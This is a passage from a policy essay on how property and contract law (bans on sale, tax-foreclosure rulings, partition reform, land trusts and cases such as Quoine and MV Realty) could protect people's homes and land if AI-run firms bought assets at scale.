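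When a reader asked Salib and Goldstein whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything, one of them accepted that the systems might own almost everything, but argued that total wealth would be so large that people with a small share could still be very rich by today's standards. The reply gave the example of South Korea, which grew rich by trading with a much larger economy. This argument is reasonable for medicine and manufactured goods but weaker for land, because growth does not create more of it. It also accepts what *Gradual Disempowerment* calls relative disempowerment.

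Salib and Goldstein also argue that AI systems with something to lose would be easier to regulate, because courts could fine them. In principle, a law could therefore give AI systems property rights on the condition that they stay within limits on what they own. However, the limits Salib and Goldstein discuss are mainly meant to stop AI systems from gaining the power to harm people.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel relies on taxation instead. He compares people's future position to that of retired Americans today, who receive roughly 20% of the income of workers with six-figure salaries. These workers pay because leaving the country or breaking the law would be worse, and AI systems might pay for similar reasons.

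If assets earn 5% a year, a 20% tax on that income equals 1% of the assets. In the flow model, returning that 1% to people each year would be enough to leave them with half of everything if AI owners bought 1% of people's assets a year. But people would have to use the money to buy assets. Most retired people spend their pensions, and a population with no wages would probably have to spend most of such a payment too.

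People would also need to keep the power to tax. A reader commenting on Patel's post argues that groups that lost their economic power, such as the European aristocracy, have rarely kept their political power. Governments now depend on people's work and the taxes they pay on it. If AI systems provided most of the revenue, a government might come to care more about keeping those systems satisfied.

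The two approaches can be combined. In Salib and Goldstein's examples, AI systems supply vaccines, and people supply computing power and maintain the machines. That trade doesn't require AI systems to own farmland or houses. A law could let them hold money and computing power while barring them, and the firms they run, from buying land and homes. It would need to cover nominees, trusts, long leases and shares in landowning companies, or AI buyers could get around it with the methods that monasteries and moneylenders used.

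## Property rules that limit sale and seizure

A rule that protects the owner works the same way whoever the buyer is, so legislators do not have to define an AI-run firm or look for its nominees. Some of these rules stop owners from selling, and others stop creditors and tax collectors from seizing an asset or from keeping more than the owner owes. These rules also have drawbacks, often for the owners they are meant to help.

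### Bans on sale

The US Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 ended the allotment of reservation land and extended the trust on existing allotments indefinitely, instead of letting it expire after 25 years. Parcels with fee patents could still be sold. By 1934, about half of all allotments had passed into private ownership, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

Tribal landholdings, which had been shrinking fast, then grew slowly, and trust land reached nearly 56 million acres by 1997. The ban on sale explains only part of this reversal, because the Act also ended the sale of surplus land, which had caused most of the loss, and let the government buy land for tribes.

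New Zealand protected Māori land much later. In 1967 its parliament was still removing protection, converting Māori land with four or fewer owners into ordinary land without needing their consent. Today the main statute on Māori land, Te Ture Whenua Māori Act 1993, makes sales difficult. If Māori freehold land has several owners, people holding at least 75% of the shares must agree to a sale. They must first offer the land to a preferred group, which includes their children, relatives with ties to the land and descendants of former owners. The Māori Land Court must then confirm the sale. If 300 people held equal shares in a block, 225 would have to agree, whereas under the 1865 Act ten could sell it.

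The 1993 Act came after Māori had lost most of their land, so it protects only the 5% or so of the country that is still Māori freehold land.

Alaska has a similar ban that covers shares. In 1971 Congress settled Alaska Native land claims by transferring about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion to new companies, mainly twelve regional ones and about 200 village ones. Alaska Natives alive at the time received shares, usually 100 in each of two companies, which they could not sell for twenty years. The ban was due to end in December 1991, and an oil or timber company could then have gained control of the land by buying out shareholders one at a time.

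In 1987, before the deadline, Congress amended the law so that the ban continues unless a company's shareholders vote to end it. None of the twelve regional companies is known to have ended it. Shareholders can still leave their shares to heirs or give them to close relatives. The amendments also protect a company's undeveloped land from property tax and most creditors.

The companies can sell land. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, several sold forest, or the right to develop it, for conservation. The ban therefore keeps the companies mostly Native-owned but does not guarantee that they keep their land.

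A ban on selling shares also means that shareholders who need money cannot sell, and that no market price shows how well the managers are doing. Outsiders cannot buy a badly run company and replace its managers. If AI agents took over managing a company under such a ban, its shareholders could keep every share and still have little control.

### What unsaleable land costs

Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020), in *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, measured how a ban on sale affects land use. The 1934 Act had left trust parcels and saleable parcels side by side on many reservations. Using satellite images, they found that saleable parcels were 13% more likely to be developed and had 35% more land in cultivation.

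Dippel and colleagues compared 160-acre plots only with others in the same two-by-two-mile square. Saleable parcels had better soil on average, which would have skewed a simple comparison, but within these squares the measured differences in soil, height and steepness almost disappeared.

The original owners might also have differed, for example if officials had issued fee patents to the best farmers. To check this, Dippel and colleagues used the year each person received an allotment. Most people got theirs when officials first divided the reservation, but children born later had to wait, so fewer of their parcels had become saleable by 1934. An owner's year of birth should have little other effect on how heirs use the land eighty years later. This method gave a larger estimate of the effect than the comparison of neighbours did.

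The study suggests two causes. First, banks rarely lend against land they cannot seize and sell. This helps explain why mobile homes, which a lender can repossess, are so common on reservations. Second, heirs to trust land usually have to share it, and the average trust allotment now has 13 owners. Heirs to saleable land can instead sell it and split the money, or one of them can borrow to buy out the others.

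Tribally owned land is no easier to sell than a trust allotment, yet between 1974 and 2012 development on both tribal and saleable land outpaced development on trust allotments by about the same amount. Much of the slower development on trust allotments may therefore come from dividing ownership of a parcel among relatives who can't buy one another out. If so, a ban on sale would do less harm to land that a tribe or trust owned as a whole.

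More development does not necessarily mean the original owners' families are better off. A satellite image of a wheat field does not show whether the owner is an allottee's granddaughter or a farmer whose grandfather bought the land when her family could not pay the tax. Dippel and colleagues estimate that the right to sell adds between $156,000 and $762,000 to the value of a 160-acre plot, but a family that has lost its plot gets none of that increase.

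An invented example shows when the right to sell would help the average owner. Suppose land worth $100,000 in trust would be worth $135,000 if its owner could sell it, and 60% of owners who gained that right parted with their land, the same share of early fee-patent holders who had lost theirs by 1908. The owners as a group would gain only if those who parted with their land received at least 57% of that $135,000. They would probably get that much if they had time to negotiate with a willing buyer, but perhaps not at a tax auction.

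Dustin Frye, who co-wrote the study, suggests lenders that work with Native communities, or gradual change like Mexico's 1992 land reform, which at first let farmers sell or lease only within their own community. He does not propose making all the remaining trust land saleable.

### An owner who wanted the ban lifted

Māori freehold status made it hard for Mare Kupa, a farmer inland from Hastings in Hawke's Bay, to sell land or borrow against it. *Maori Land* (2026), a New Zealand law blog's digest of the case, reports that in 2021 the Māori Land Court let him divide eight residential sections from his farm, on condition that they remained Māori freehold land. Four years later he had received no firm offers. Banks would not lend on the land because they would have had few possible buyers for it if he failed to repay.

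Kupa had debts on the farm and risked a forced sale. In March 2026, Judge Stone let him convert four of the eight sections into general land, which anyone can buy. The sales could raise at least $700,000. The judge called this a one-off and said the court was unlikely to approve more conversions to pay his debts.

The ban had protected the sections from outside buyers but endangered the farm, so lifting it on half of them was a sensible compromise. Debt was again making protected land saleable, but this time the owner had asked for the change and a judge had limited how much land it covered. The order did not require Kupa to spend the proceeds on the debt. Courts that make similar exceptions could add that condition, since otherwise an owner might sell the sections and still lose the farm.

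### What creditors cannot take

Homestead exemptions protect a home without preventing its owner from selling it. They stop most creditors from forcing the sale of a debtor's home, usually up to a certain value. Texas adopted one of the first in 1839, while it was an independent republic, and most US states followed. (Many states use the same name for a discount on property tax, which is a separate benefit.)

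Suppose a family owns a $200,000 home with an $80,000 mortgage and owes $30,000 on credit cards. Its stake in the home is $120,000. The card company can force a sale if the state protects only $50,000 of that stake, but not if the state protects a stake of up to $150,000.

Most exemptions do not stop a bank from foreclosing on a mortgage or a county from selling a home for unpaid tax. An exemption would not have protected Tsomah's allotment from the tax collector. It would not have helped the Heretaunga owners either, because they had leased the land to Tanner's group and did not live on it.

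Exemptions can also make borrowing harder, because a lender that cannot seize a home has more reason to avoid a customer who owns little else. In 1997 Reint Gropp, John Karl Scholz and Michelle White found that people with few assets had less access to credit in states with generous exemptions and paid more for car loans. They also found that richer households in those states borrowed more.

### Tyler, Pung and the price at auction

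In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), the US Supreme Court limited what a government may keep when it seizes a home for unpaid tax. Geraldine Tyler owed about $15,000 in tax, interest and penalties on a flat in Minneapolis. The county sold it for $40,000 and kept all the money. The Court held unanimously that the Constitution entitled her to the surplus.

But a surplus depends on what someone bids. For example, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pung v. Isabella County* (2026) describes how a Michigan family, the Pungs, twice won disputes with an assessor over a tax exemption for their home. They still owed some property tax and refused to pay it, so the county foreclosed.

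| *Pung v. Isabella County* | Amount |
|---|---|
| Tax owed | $2,242 |
| Assessed value of the home | $194,400 |
| Price at the tax auction | $76,008 |
| Surplus due to the family's estate | $73,766 |

The winning bidder later resold the home for $195,000, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Michigan* (2026). The estate argued that it should receive the home's market value, less the tax. On 23 June 2026, the Court rejected that argument and held that the auction price is the right starting point, at least if the sale is fairly conducted by the standards of past tax sales. Based on the assessed value, the family lost $118,392 over a debt of $2,242.

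The Court relied mainly on history, since English and American law had long required tax collectors to return the surplus and nothing more. The Court also reasoned that few counties would collect taxes through home sales if they owed the owner the home's assessed value less the tax. Under that rule, the county would have had to pay about $192,000 after selling the home for $76,000. The Court added that owners can generally avoid a tax sale. That was probably true of the Pungs, who chose not to pay, but it is less true of a household with a valuable home and very little cash.

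The Court vacated the judgment and sent the case back to the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which may consider whether the county's procedure was unfair. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court says Michigan family may continue challenge after county took home* (2026) gives the family's side. Karpchuk and Lycoyannis (2026) note in *Pung v. Isabella County Clarifies the Post-Tyler Tax Foreclosure Landscape* that several justices found the facts troubling and stressed that owners can still challenge unfair foreclosure procedures.

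The Court also did not decide what happens when an official sells more than the debt requires. In 1879 a Massachusetts court made a sheriff who had sold nine of a taxpayer's cows, when seven would have covered the tax, pay the market value of the other two. A similar rule for land could matter a great deal where a parcel is easy to divide. At Heretaunga, the debts were less than half the block's sale price.

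Under *Tyler*, a county cannot profit from selling a home for more than the tax owed, but it has no reason to seek a high price. The ruling also offers little protection when a private investor pays the tax and later takes the whole property without bidding its value. Illinois is phasing out such a system under a law signed on 10 July 2026, according to The Real Deal's *Pritzker signs law ending predatory tax sales* (2026). States could go further and require that an agent offer a foreclosed home on the open market before any auction. *Pung* neither requires nor prevents this.

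### Postponing the tax

Tax deferral can prevent the sale. The owner stays in the home while the unpaid tax builds up with interest as a debt against it, until the owner sells or dies. Texas, for example, lets homeowners aged 65 or over postpone tax on their homes at 5% interest.

Deferring its tax bills would let the family described earlier stay in its home and keep most of its wealth. The home is worth $300,000 and rises in value by 8% a year, while the family's income stays the same. If the family postponed every bill at 5% compound interest, it would owe about $316,000 after 20 years, less than a quarter of the home's value by then.

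If the home did not rise in value, the debt would reach about $156,000, or 52% of the home's value, and the heirs might have to sell it. Deferral therefore works best where rising prices cause the problem, as they would if AI-run firms bid up homes in a neighbourhood. Counties also have to wait for their money, unless the state pays them in the meantime.

Heirs often miss out on tax relief because the county still lists a dead relative as the owner. *Simple Legal Tool Helps Families Keep Inherited Property* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a cheap remedy called an heirship affidavit, which is a sworn statement of who inherited the home and how they were related to the previous owner. About a quarter of the lawyers in a survey were unsure whether or how they could use one. *Keeping It In the Family* (National Consumer Law Center, 2024) recommends that more tax relief programmes accept heirs and that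 more states reform partition sales.

### Partition reform

The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Partition of Heirs Property Act* (2010) is a model law that states can adopt to make forced auctions of heirs' property harder. It applies where relatives have a substantial share and the co-owners have no written agreement about partition.

Under the procedure described in Oklahoma Farm Report's *Don't Lose the Farm* (2026), a co-owner who asks for partition must post a conspicuous sign on the property, so that relatives who never received the court papers are more likely to hear about the case. An independent appraiser values the property, and the co-owners have 30 days to dispute the figure. The others can then buy out the co-owner who asked for a sale.

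If nobody does, the court considers dividing the land. It weighs how practical that would be, how long the family has owned the land, who has paid for its upkeep and what a sale would disrupt. If the court orders a sale, a broker normally lists the property at the value the court has set. According to *Uniform Partition of Heirs Property Act*, a summary of Nevada's version of the law, the court can use other methods if no one offers that much in a reasonable time. The court's value is therefore a starting price, not a guaranteed minimum.

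The Act would make a large difference to the 64 cousins described earlier, who lost a $320,000 farm after a trader bought one share for $2,000.

| Outcome for the farm (illustrative) | Old rules | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of stopping the trader | About $157,500 | $5,000 to buy the trader's share |
| Sale price if nobody stops it | $160,000 at auction | Up to $320,000 on the open market |
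| Each cousin's share of the sale | $2,500 | Up to $5,000 |
| Trader's gain before legal costs | $160,500 | At most $3,000, unless the trader also buys the farm cheaply |

The trader can still buy shares from willing cousins. The Uniform Law Commission's *Why Your State Should Adopt the Uniform Partition of Heirs Property Act* (2026) presents this as an advantage, since relatives who want money can sell. But an AI agent could find and write to all 64 cousins at little cost, and the Act would not stop it from buying every share by agreement. The Act only makes it much less profitable to buy one share and then sue for partition.

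By August 2025, 26 states had adopted the Uniform Partition of Heirs' Property Act, according to *Understanding and Quantifying Heirs' Property in New York City and Their Implications* (Bazile, 2026). Rhode Island's governor signed its version on 19 June 2026 (FastDemocracy, *An Act Relating to Property -- Uniform Partition of Heirs' Property Act*, 2026), bringing the total to at least 27. The adopting states include Alabama, Georgia, Mississippi and South Carolina, where heirs' property is common.

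Nobody has shown how much land the Act has saved. The National Association of Realtors, which supports the Act, claimed in slides from 2022 that states such as Georgia and South Carolina had seen far fewer abusive lawsuits and much higher sale prices. LiKEN's pilot study, *Examining the Efficacy of the Uniform Partition of Heirs’ Property Act*, tried to test whether the number of cases had fallen, but it found few cases, and the records were too poor for a reliable answer. It also found lawyers in Georgia and Alabama who doubted that many of their colleagues or judges knew of the Act.

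Bazile examined 164 New York City lawsuits that were filed between April and October 2024 and probably involved heirs' property. The state had adopted the Act more than four years earlier. Bazile flagged 23 of the lawsuits (14%) as likely predatory. Often, a company bought one heir's share and then asked the court to order a sale, much as the land traders had done. The practice therefore continued after the reform, but without a count from before it, we can't tell whether the practice became rarer.

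The right to buy out a trader also helps only people who can pay. The New York homes in Bazile's study had an average value of about $1.14 million, so a quarter share would cost about $285,000. New York's version requires the parties to attend a settlement conference and gives heirs who live in the home the first chance to buy, but neither provides the money. Bazile recommends affordable loans alongside free legal help.

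Lawyers can be too expensive even where shares are cheap. The Center for Public Integrity cites a 2021 study in which nearly all of 15 lawyers in Georgia and Alabama said these owners typically couldn't afford legal advice. Cole (2021) criticises the Act on similar grounds in *For the “Wealthy and Legally Savvy”*, arguing that its weaknesses fall on low-income Black families.

### Getting assets back

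Most of these rules slow the loss of assets, but a right of first refusal can return some of those assets. It lets a chosen person or group buy an asset before an outsider does, usually by matching the outsider's offer. Since 1980, Washington, D.C., has given tenants a chance to buy their building when the landlord sells.

Such a right is useless to people who cannot raise the money to buy. It can also lower bids, since a buyer may not want to spend money inspecting a property that someone else can claim at the last minute. The larger problem for return flow is that the right applies only when the owner sells. In the slowest case in the flow model, an AI-run firm keeps each home for 320 years, so the neighbours would get only one chance to buy it in that time. A right to buy the home back at a fixed date would do more for return flow because it would not depend on the owner deciding to sell.

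Community land trusts keep homes available to local buyers from one sale to the next. A nonprofit trust owns the land, sells only the house, and leases the land to the buyer, usually for 99 years. The homeowner agrees to resell at a price set by a formula, normally to a low- or moderate-income household.

Suppose the trust sells a $300,000 home for $200,000, and the home's market value rises to $400,000 over ten years. If the formula gives the owner a quarter of the increase, the next buyer pays $225,000. An AI-run firm could not buy the home even by offering $400,000. But the seller gives up $75,000 of the increase and may struggle to afford a home at market price afterwards.

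Emily Thaden's survey for the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy found that, at the end of 2010, lenders were foreclosing on 0.46% of mortgages on land trust homes, compared with 4.63% of US mortgages generally. Part of the gap probably comes from how the trusts choose buyers, but many trusts also step in when an owner falls behind on payments.

The community land trust began as an attempt to protect Black farmers. In 1969 civil rights activists founded New Communities, which owned more than 5,000 acres in south-west Georgia. It lost the land to foreclosure in 1985, after droughts and a long struggle to get an emergency loan from the Department of Agriculture. A resale formula limits the price at which homeowners can sell, but it does not protect a trust from its creditors. A trust can hold land for its members indefinitely, as a monastery could, as long as it stays out of debt or the law protects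 its land from seizure.

### Homes, shares, wages and data

These rules work best for homes and land because each parcel has a fixed location and a public record of its owner. Other assets need different versions of the rules, and for some assets the rules do not work.

| Asset | Rules that could cover it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Homes and farms | All of them | Less credit and fewer buyers |
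| Shares in a company formed for a group | Ban on sale, first refusal | Owners cannot easily leave or replace managers |
| Pensions | Ban on early sale, limits on seizure | Owners cannot use the money in an emergency |
| Ordinary listed shares | Some limits on seizure | A ban on sale would destroy their main advantage |
| Wages | Limits on seizure | No rule about debt can preserve a job |
| Data | Almost none | The buyer can keep a copy |

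Pensions are the most promising financial asset for limits on sale and seizure. US law already stops workers from selling most private pension rights in advance and stops most creditors from seizing them. If AI reduced wages, a government could give people shares in AI-run firms on similar terms. Owners could not sell the shares in a bad year and would keep the dividends, though they would have no more control over the firms than pension savers have now.

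Federal law also generally stops ordinary creditors from taking more than a quarter of a worker's take-home pay. This limit protects wages from seizure, but it doesn't help a worker whose firm replaces them with an AI agent, because the firm hasn't seized anything. Data is even harder to protect with such rules, because the seller and every later buyer can all keep copies. Returning a copy of a medical record to the person who sold it would not take the information away from the firm.

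## Contract rules that test each bargain

An owner who signs a bad deal can ask a court to cancel it, even if no property rule protects the home or land. Judges may do so if the other side lied, abused the owner's trust or exploited someone who could not protect their own interests. The same rules would apply if the buyer were an AI-run firm. But they developed to deal with gross unfairness, so they might not cover a skilled AI agent that gains only a little from each seller.

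### Grounds for cancelling a deal

An owner can cancel a sale for misrepresentation if the buyer persuaded her to sell by making a false statement. Suppose a firm's AI agent tells an orchard owner that the county is about to close her only road. If that is untrue and she sells to the firm because of it, she can probably get the orchard back, and the firm can't defend itself by saying that its software made the statement.

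It is usually lawful to stay silent about the other party's mistake when making a contract. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a case about trading software, relies partly on an English case from 1871 in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing they were old. The English judges said a seller could enforce such a sale even after noticing the buyer's error, as long as the seller had not deceived the buyer or promised old oats. By the same reasoning, an agent that notices an owner undervaluing her land has no general duty to correct her.

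Undue influence covers people the seller trusted or depended on, such as a carer or financial adviser. A firm that writes to a seller it has never dealt with has no such relationship with her. A court might see it differently if she had relied for years on an AI assistant's financial advice and the company behind the assistant also wanted her land.

Unconscionability covers exploitation more broadly. In Florida, according to the Hillsborough County Circuit Court's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment*, a contract is unconscionable only if the person lacked a meaningful choice when signing and the terms unreasonably favour the other side. The harsher the terms, the less evidence the court needs that choice was missing, but it always needs some. Singapore's narrower version requires that the other side exploited a serious weakness, such as an illness or a combination of poverty and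 ignorance. The other side must then prove that the deal was fair.

Mistake is the fourth ground. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was wrong about a basic term, such as the price, and the other side knew about the error. If the other side did not know but should have, a court can cancel the contract only if that side also behaved improperly. When two programs make the contract, it is unclear whose knowledge counts.

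### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and made most of the standing offers on it, using a program that took prices from other exchanges. In April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, so the exchange gradually ran short of offers.

The trading firm B2C2 used software written mostly by its director, Maxime Boonen. For times when the exchange had no offers, Boonen had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

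On 19 April, the shortage of offers made Quoine's system treat two customers as unable to repay ether they had borrowed. The system automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. In 13 trades, the customers paid about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. Both programs were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output, and nobody made a decision when the trades happened. The majority therefore looked at what Boonen knew between writing the software and the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the price, and whether he had set the price to exploit such a mistake. They agreed with the trial judge that Boonen mainly wanted to protect B2C2 if something unexpected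 happened. They added that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning what had happened. When Boonen saw the trades the next morning, he emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown".

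The majority's test is hard to apply to an agent that runs on a large language model, because no programmer chooses its offers in advance. The model's developer does not know about the orchard, and the firm using the agent may know only the budget. If courts asked only what the developer and the firm knew, a firm could benefit from staying ignorant. The test would still cover a firm that told its agent to look for confused owners, or that learned of an owner's mistake and let the agent carry on.

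The trial judge expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have minds of their own. Courts could, for example, treat the agent's records as evidence of what the firm knew. If the agent had recorded that an owner typed $120,000 when she meant $1.2 million, a court would have better evidence than it usually gets of what a human buyer was thinking.

### What the orchard's owner would have to prove

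Suppose the orchard would normally sell for $1.2 million, and its owner accepts $1.04 million from an AI agent. That is about 13% less, similar to the gap Anthropic found between stronger and weaker agents in Project Deal. The agent got this price without lying, by judging the owner's messages well and waiting.

| Ground | What she would have to prove | Why she would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
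| Misrepresentation | A false statement persuaded her to sell | The agent made none |
| Undue influence | She trusted or depended on the buyer | They were strangers |
| Unconscionability | She lacked a real choice and the terms were very one-sided | She could have refused, and got 87% of the market price |
| Mistake | She was wrong about a term and the buyer knew | She knew the price and meant to accept it |

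She would also have to notice the gap, and many people with the weaker agent in Project Deal did not. Two honest valuers could easily disagree by 13% about an orchard. Even in *Quoine*, a price 250 times the market rate was not enough by itself to void the trades.

Judges have good reason not to cancel sales over gaps this small. If they did, buyers who had paid 13% too much could cancel too, and sellers could not safely spend the money from a sale. But a firm that gained $160,000 on each of 1,000 orchards would make $160 million, and each seller would probably lose in court.

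An owner who was ill or confused would have a better case. If a buyer approached a sick owner in bed, as Hikairo reported from Hawke's Bay, and exploited the illness, the buyer would have to show under Singapore's test that the sale was fair. Poverty alone would probably not be enough. Tsomah, who sold her allotment to pay her debts, would have struggled to cancel the sale if her buyer had paid a reasonable price and played no part in creating them.

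### MV Realty's 34,000 contracts

From October 2018, MV Realty, a Florida estate agency, offered homeowners cash for the exclusive right to sell their homes at any time in the next 40 years. It reached them through salespeople and automated voicemails. The payment was about 0.3% of the home's value, according to a letter to the company from three US senators, published by the Senate Aging Committee (2023).

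Owners who sold through anyone else owed MV Realty 3% of the home's value. On a $300,000 home, the owner received $900 and might later owe $9,000. As a loan repaid after ten years, that would carry interest of about 26% a year. If the home had doubled in value by then, the fee would be $18,000. An owner who used MV Realty and was happy with its work kept the $900, though North Carolina alleged that its agents often failed to do even basic tasks.

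The contract was difficult to leave. *Minnesota Joins List of States Suing MV Realty* (2024), from ALTA, the trade association for title insurers, describes its terms in Minnesota. If MV Realty failed to sell a home within six months, the owner had 60 days to find another agent and complete a sale at the original asking price or more. An owner who sold later or for less still owed the fee. Foreclosure could also trigger the fee, and the contract bound the owner's heirs.

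MV Realty recorded a notice of each contract in the county's property records. Lenders and title companies would not go ahead with a sale or a new mortgage until MV Realty dealt with the notice. Homeowners kept title, but they lost some control over the home and some of the benefit of owning it.

By November 2022 the company had about 34,000 contracts in 33 states, including 9,303 in Florida. The Hillsborough County court found that the company had borrowed about $67.5 million to expand and had valued its contracts at about $120 million. It left nearly seven million voicemails in 2021 and 2022, roughly 200 for every contract. By 2023 it had collected $18.4 million in termination fees, which made up 57% of that year's revenue.

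Many owners had little chance to read what they signed. The senators' letter describes signings that took minutes, some on car bonnets, after which the notary left with the only copies. It also cites an analysis that found 69% of the company's mortgages in Philadelphia were on the homes of Black owners, who made up 37% of the city's homeowners. MV Realty defended the programme in a statement quoted in WTSP's *'We almost lost our house'*, saying it had helped more than 35,000 satisfied homeowners.

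| Date | Event | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Florida sues | 4 years 1 month |
| September 2023 | Six states have sued, and MV Realty files for bankruptcy | 4 years 11 months |
| June 2024 | 30 states have passed laws against such contracts | 5 years 8 months |
| February 2025 | Florida court orders the company to end its contracts there | 6 years 4 months |
| December 2025 | Florida announces a final judgment | 7 years 2 months |
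| August 2026 | Arizona sues | 7 years 10 months |

The first lawsuits soon had some effect. MV Realty signed no new contracts in Georgia after November 2022 and suspended the programme nationally a few months later. Removing the existing claims took much longer, and in the meantime owners who wanted to sell or borrow often had to pay.

The Florida court held that the contracts were unconscionable. Homeowners could not negotiate the printed terms and had too little time to understand them. The terms also made owners take disputes to private arbitration while letting MV Realty sue in court. In Georgia, the Fulton County Superior Court's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) held that the fee was an unenforceable penalty and required the company to refund it. The judge also found that the contracts were for personal services, so they did not create rights in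 the land and the company should never have recorded them.

Several other states obtained settlements or judgments in 2026. MV Realty's payments were fairly small:

- $3 million in Florida, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Secures Judgment Against MV Realty* (2025)
- $400,000 in Massachusetts, after the suspended part of the settlement described in the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Reaches $2.25 Million Settlement with MV Realty* (2026)
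- $1.3 million in North Carolina, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Wins MV Realty Case* (2026)
- about $2.5 million in California, according to HousingWire's *California settlement forces MV Realty to void homeowner contracts*.

These total about $7.2 million, less than half of the fees the company had collected by 2023. Losing the contracts probably cost it much more.

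State legislatures acted faster than most of the courts. AARP (2024), which campaigns for older Americans, counted 30 states that had passed laws within two years, and ALTA's *Non-Title Recorded Agreements for Personal Service* lists 33 with bans in force by March 2026. New York's bill, described in ALTA's *New York Prohibits Unfair Real Estate Fee Agreements* (2025), makes such contracts unenforceable, prohibits recording them and penalises anyone who does. Under these laws, owners don't have to prove that their own contract was unfair. But each law bans a type of contract that legislators had already seen, so a firm could try a different one.

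AI agents could make this slower to correct. MV Realty signed about 23 contracts a day. A firm whose agents signed 1,000 a day would reach 34,000 in just over a month. One ruling could deal with all 9,303 Florida contracts because they used nearly the same form. If an agent negotiated different terms with each owner, the firm could argue that owners had a choice, and a ruling on one contract might not settle the others.

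### Rules that apply before signing

A law could require firms to tell owners when they are dealing with an AI agent. This would cost a firm almost nothing and might prompt some owners to get help, but owners still would not know whether the price was good. Describing the agent's ability would be harder, since few owners could judge what a model's name or test scores meant for their sale. Disclosing what the firm had recently paid for similar land would be more useful.

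A cooling-off period lets people cancel for a few days after signing. US law already gives homeowners three business days to cancel many loans secured on their homes, but MV Realty advertised its payment as "not a loan". A cooling-off period would have helped people whom a notary had rushed, if they had a copy to read. It would do less about a fee that appeared ten years later or a price gap the owner never noticed. It also would not slow a firm much, because two-week waits on 1,000 sales can all run at the same time.

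Independent advice deals with the price gap more directly. If a valuation and a lawyer cost the orchard's owner $3,000, she would come out ahead by recovering 2% of the $160,000 she stood to lose. But few people would spend $1,000 on advice about a $900 payment, so the law could make the firm pay for an adviser of the owner's choice. At $1,000 per contract, this would have cost MV Realty about $34 million, half of what it borrowed. Such a rule would restore some of the cost per deal that AI agents remove, but it might also make some small, useful deals too expensive to be worth making.

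Requiring notarised human signatures for homes and land would achieve little by itself. MV Realty already sent notaries, who, according to the Massachusetts attorney general, knew nothing about the product and rushed people into signing. Spending an hour with each of the 34,000 owners would have taken about four full-time notaries over the four years. The notary's duties therefore matter more than the signature. In Germany, a notary must read a land contract aloud and explain it, and a consumer buying from or selling to a business normally gets the draft two weeks beforehand.

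A cap on contract length would have damaged MV Realty's business most. The Georgia court found that the company chose 40-year contracts so that enough owners would sell their homes during the term for it to make a profit. With a one-year cap, it would have had to ask every owner again each year. An AI agent could do that cheaply, but the owner could refuse each time. County offices could also reject contracts that exceeded the cap, without waiting for a lawsuit. But a cap would not affect outright sales, which transfer everything at once.

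Firms should not be able to bargain these protections away. If an owner can waive advice or a cooling-off period, an agent can offer her $200 to do so, and the owners who most need cash are the most likely to accept. A ban on waivers would inconvenience some owners who understand the deal and need the money tomorrow. For a home or a farm, that seems acceptable, especially if the law allows exceptions for emergencies.

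### When lawsuits are cheap

MV Realty also used the courts itself, bringing foreclosure actions against homeowners in Georgia and suing others across Florida, according to WTSP's *State lawsuit advances against Florida realty company accused of 'swindling' homeowners*. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to become "consumers of law" that use contracts and courts to carry out their tasks. For example, an agent might buy market data and sue if the supplier failed to deliver it. Kolt notes that agents have no legal standing to sue and might have to hire people to help. An AI-run firm doesn't have this problem because the company can sue in its own name.

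Cheap lawsuits would make weak claims worth bringing. Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of winning a claim for a $9,000 fee, and each side pays its own costs. The claim is worth $900 on average, so the firm will not sue if a lawsuit costs $6,000. If an AI agent cuts that cost to $300, the firm can expect to make $600 by suing.

The owner may still need a lawyer who charges $6,000. Defending the case would then cost her $6,900 on average, including the 10% chance of losing $9,000. She would save money by settling for $5,000, even though she would probably win. If she also had an agent that could prepare her defence for $300, her average cost would fall to $1,200 and she could refuse to settle for more than that.

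Agents acting for consumers could therefore restore much of the balance between consumers and firms. They would help most with the simplest problem, which is that many people never answer a lawsuit. US courts generally require a company to appear through a lawyer but let individuals represent themselves, so an owner who uses an agent might save more on legal costs than the firm. But her agent might be weaker than the firm's, and the firm could learn from thousands of similar cases.

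If cheaper filing led both sides to bring more cases, the queues would grow because there would be no more judges to hear them. Delay would help whichever side could wait. An owner fighting foreclosure could stay in her home during the delay, but an owner who needed to remove a recorded claim before selling might pay the fee to avoid losing her buyer.

Public authorities could use agents as well. MV Realty's notices, including more than 3,300 in Georgia, were in public records from the start. Software that searched those records for recurring company names could have found the pattern years before most states sued.

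Because courts answer questions about agents slowly and after the event, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public register linking each agent to a legally responsible person or company, and software that checks each agent's actions against the law as it acts. Such a system might block a banned 40-year contract before anyone signed it, but it would allow a lawful purchase no matter how many the firm had already made.

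### Sales that pass one at a time

Kolt warns that agents that obey every existing law could still make small decisions that are "individually benign but collectively destructive", although corporations have long posed a similar problem. Even in the MV Realty cases, the number of contracts was not itself the wrong. The Georgia court counted each of the 3,306 recorded notices as a separate violation, so there would have been no violations if each notice had been lawful.

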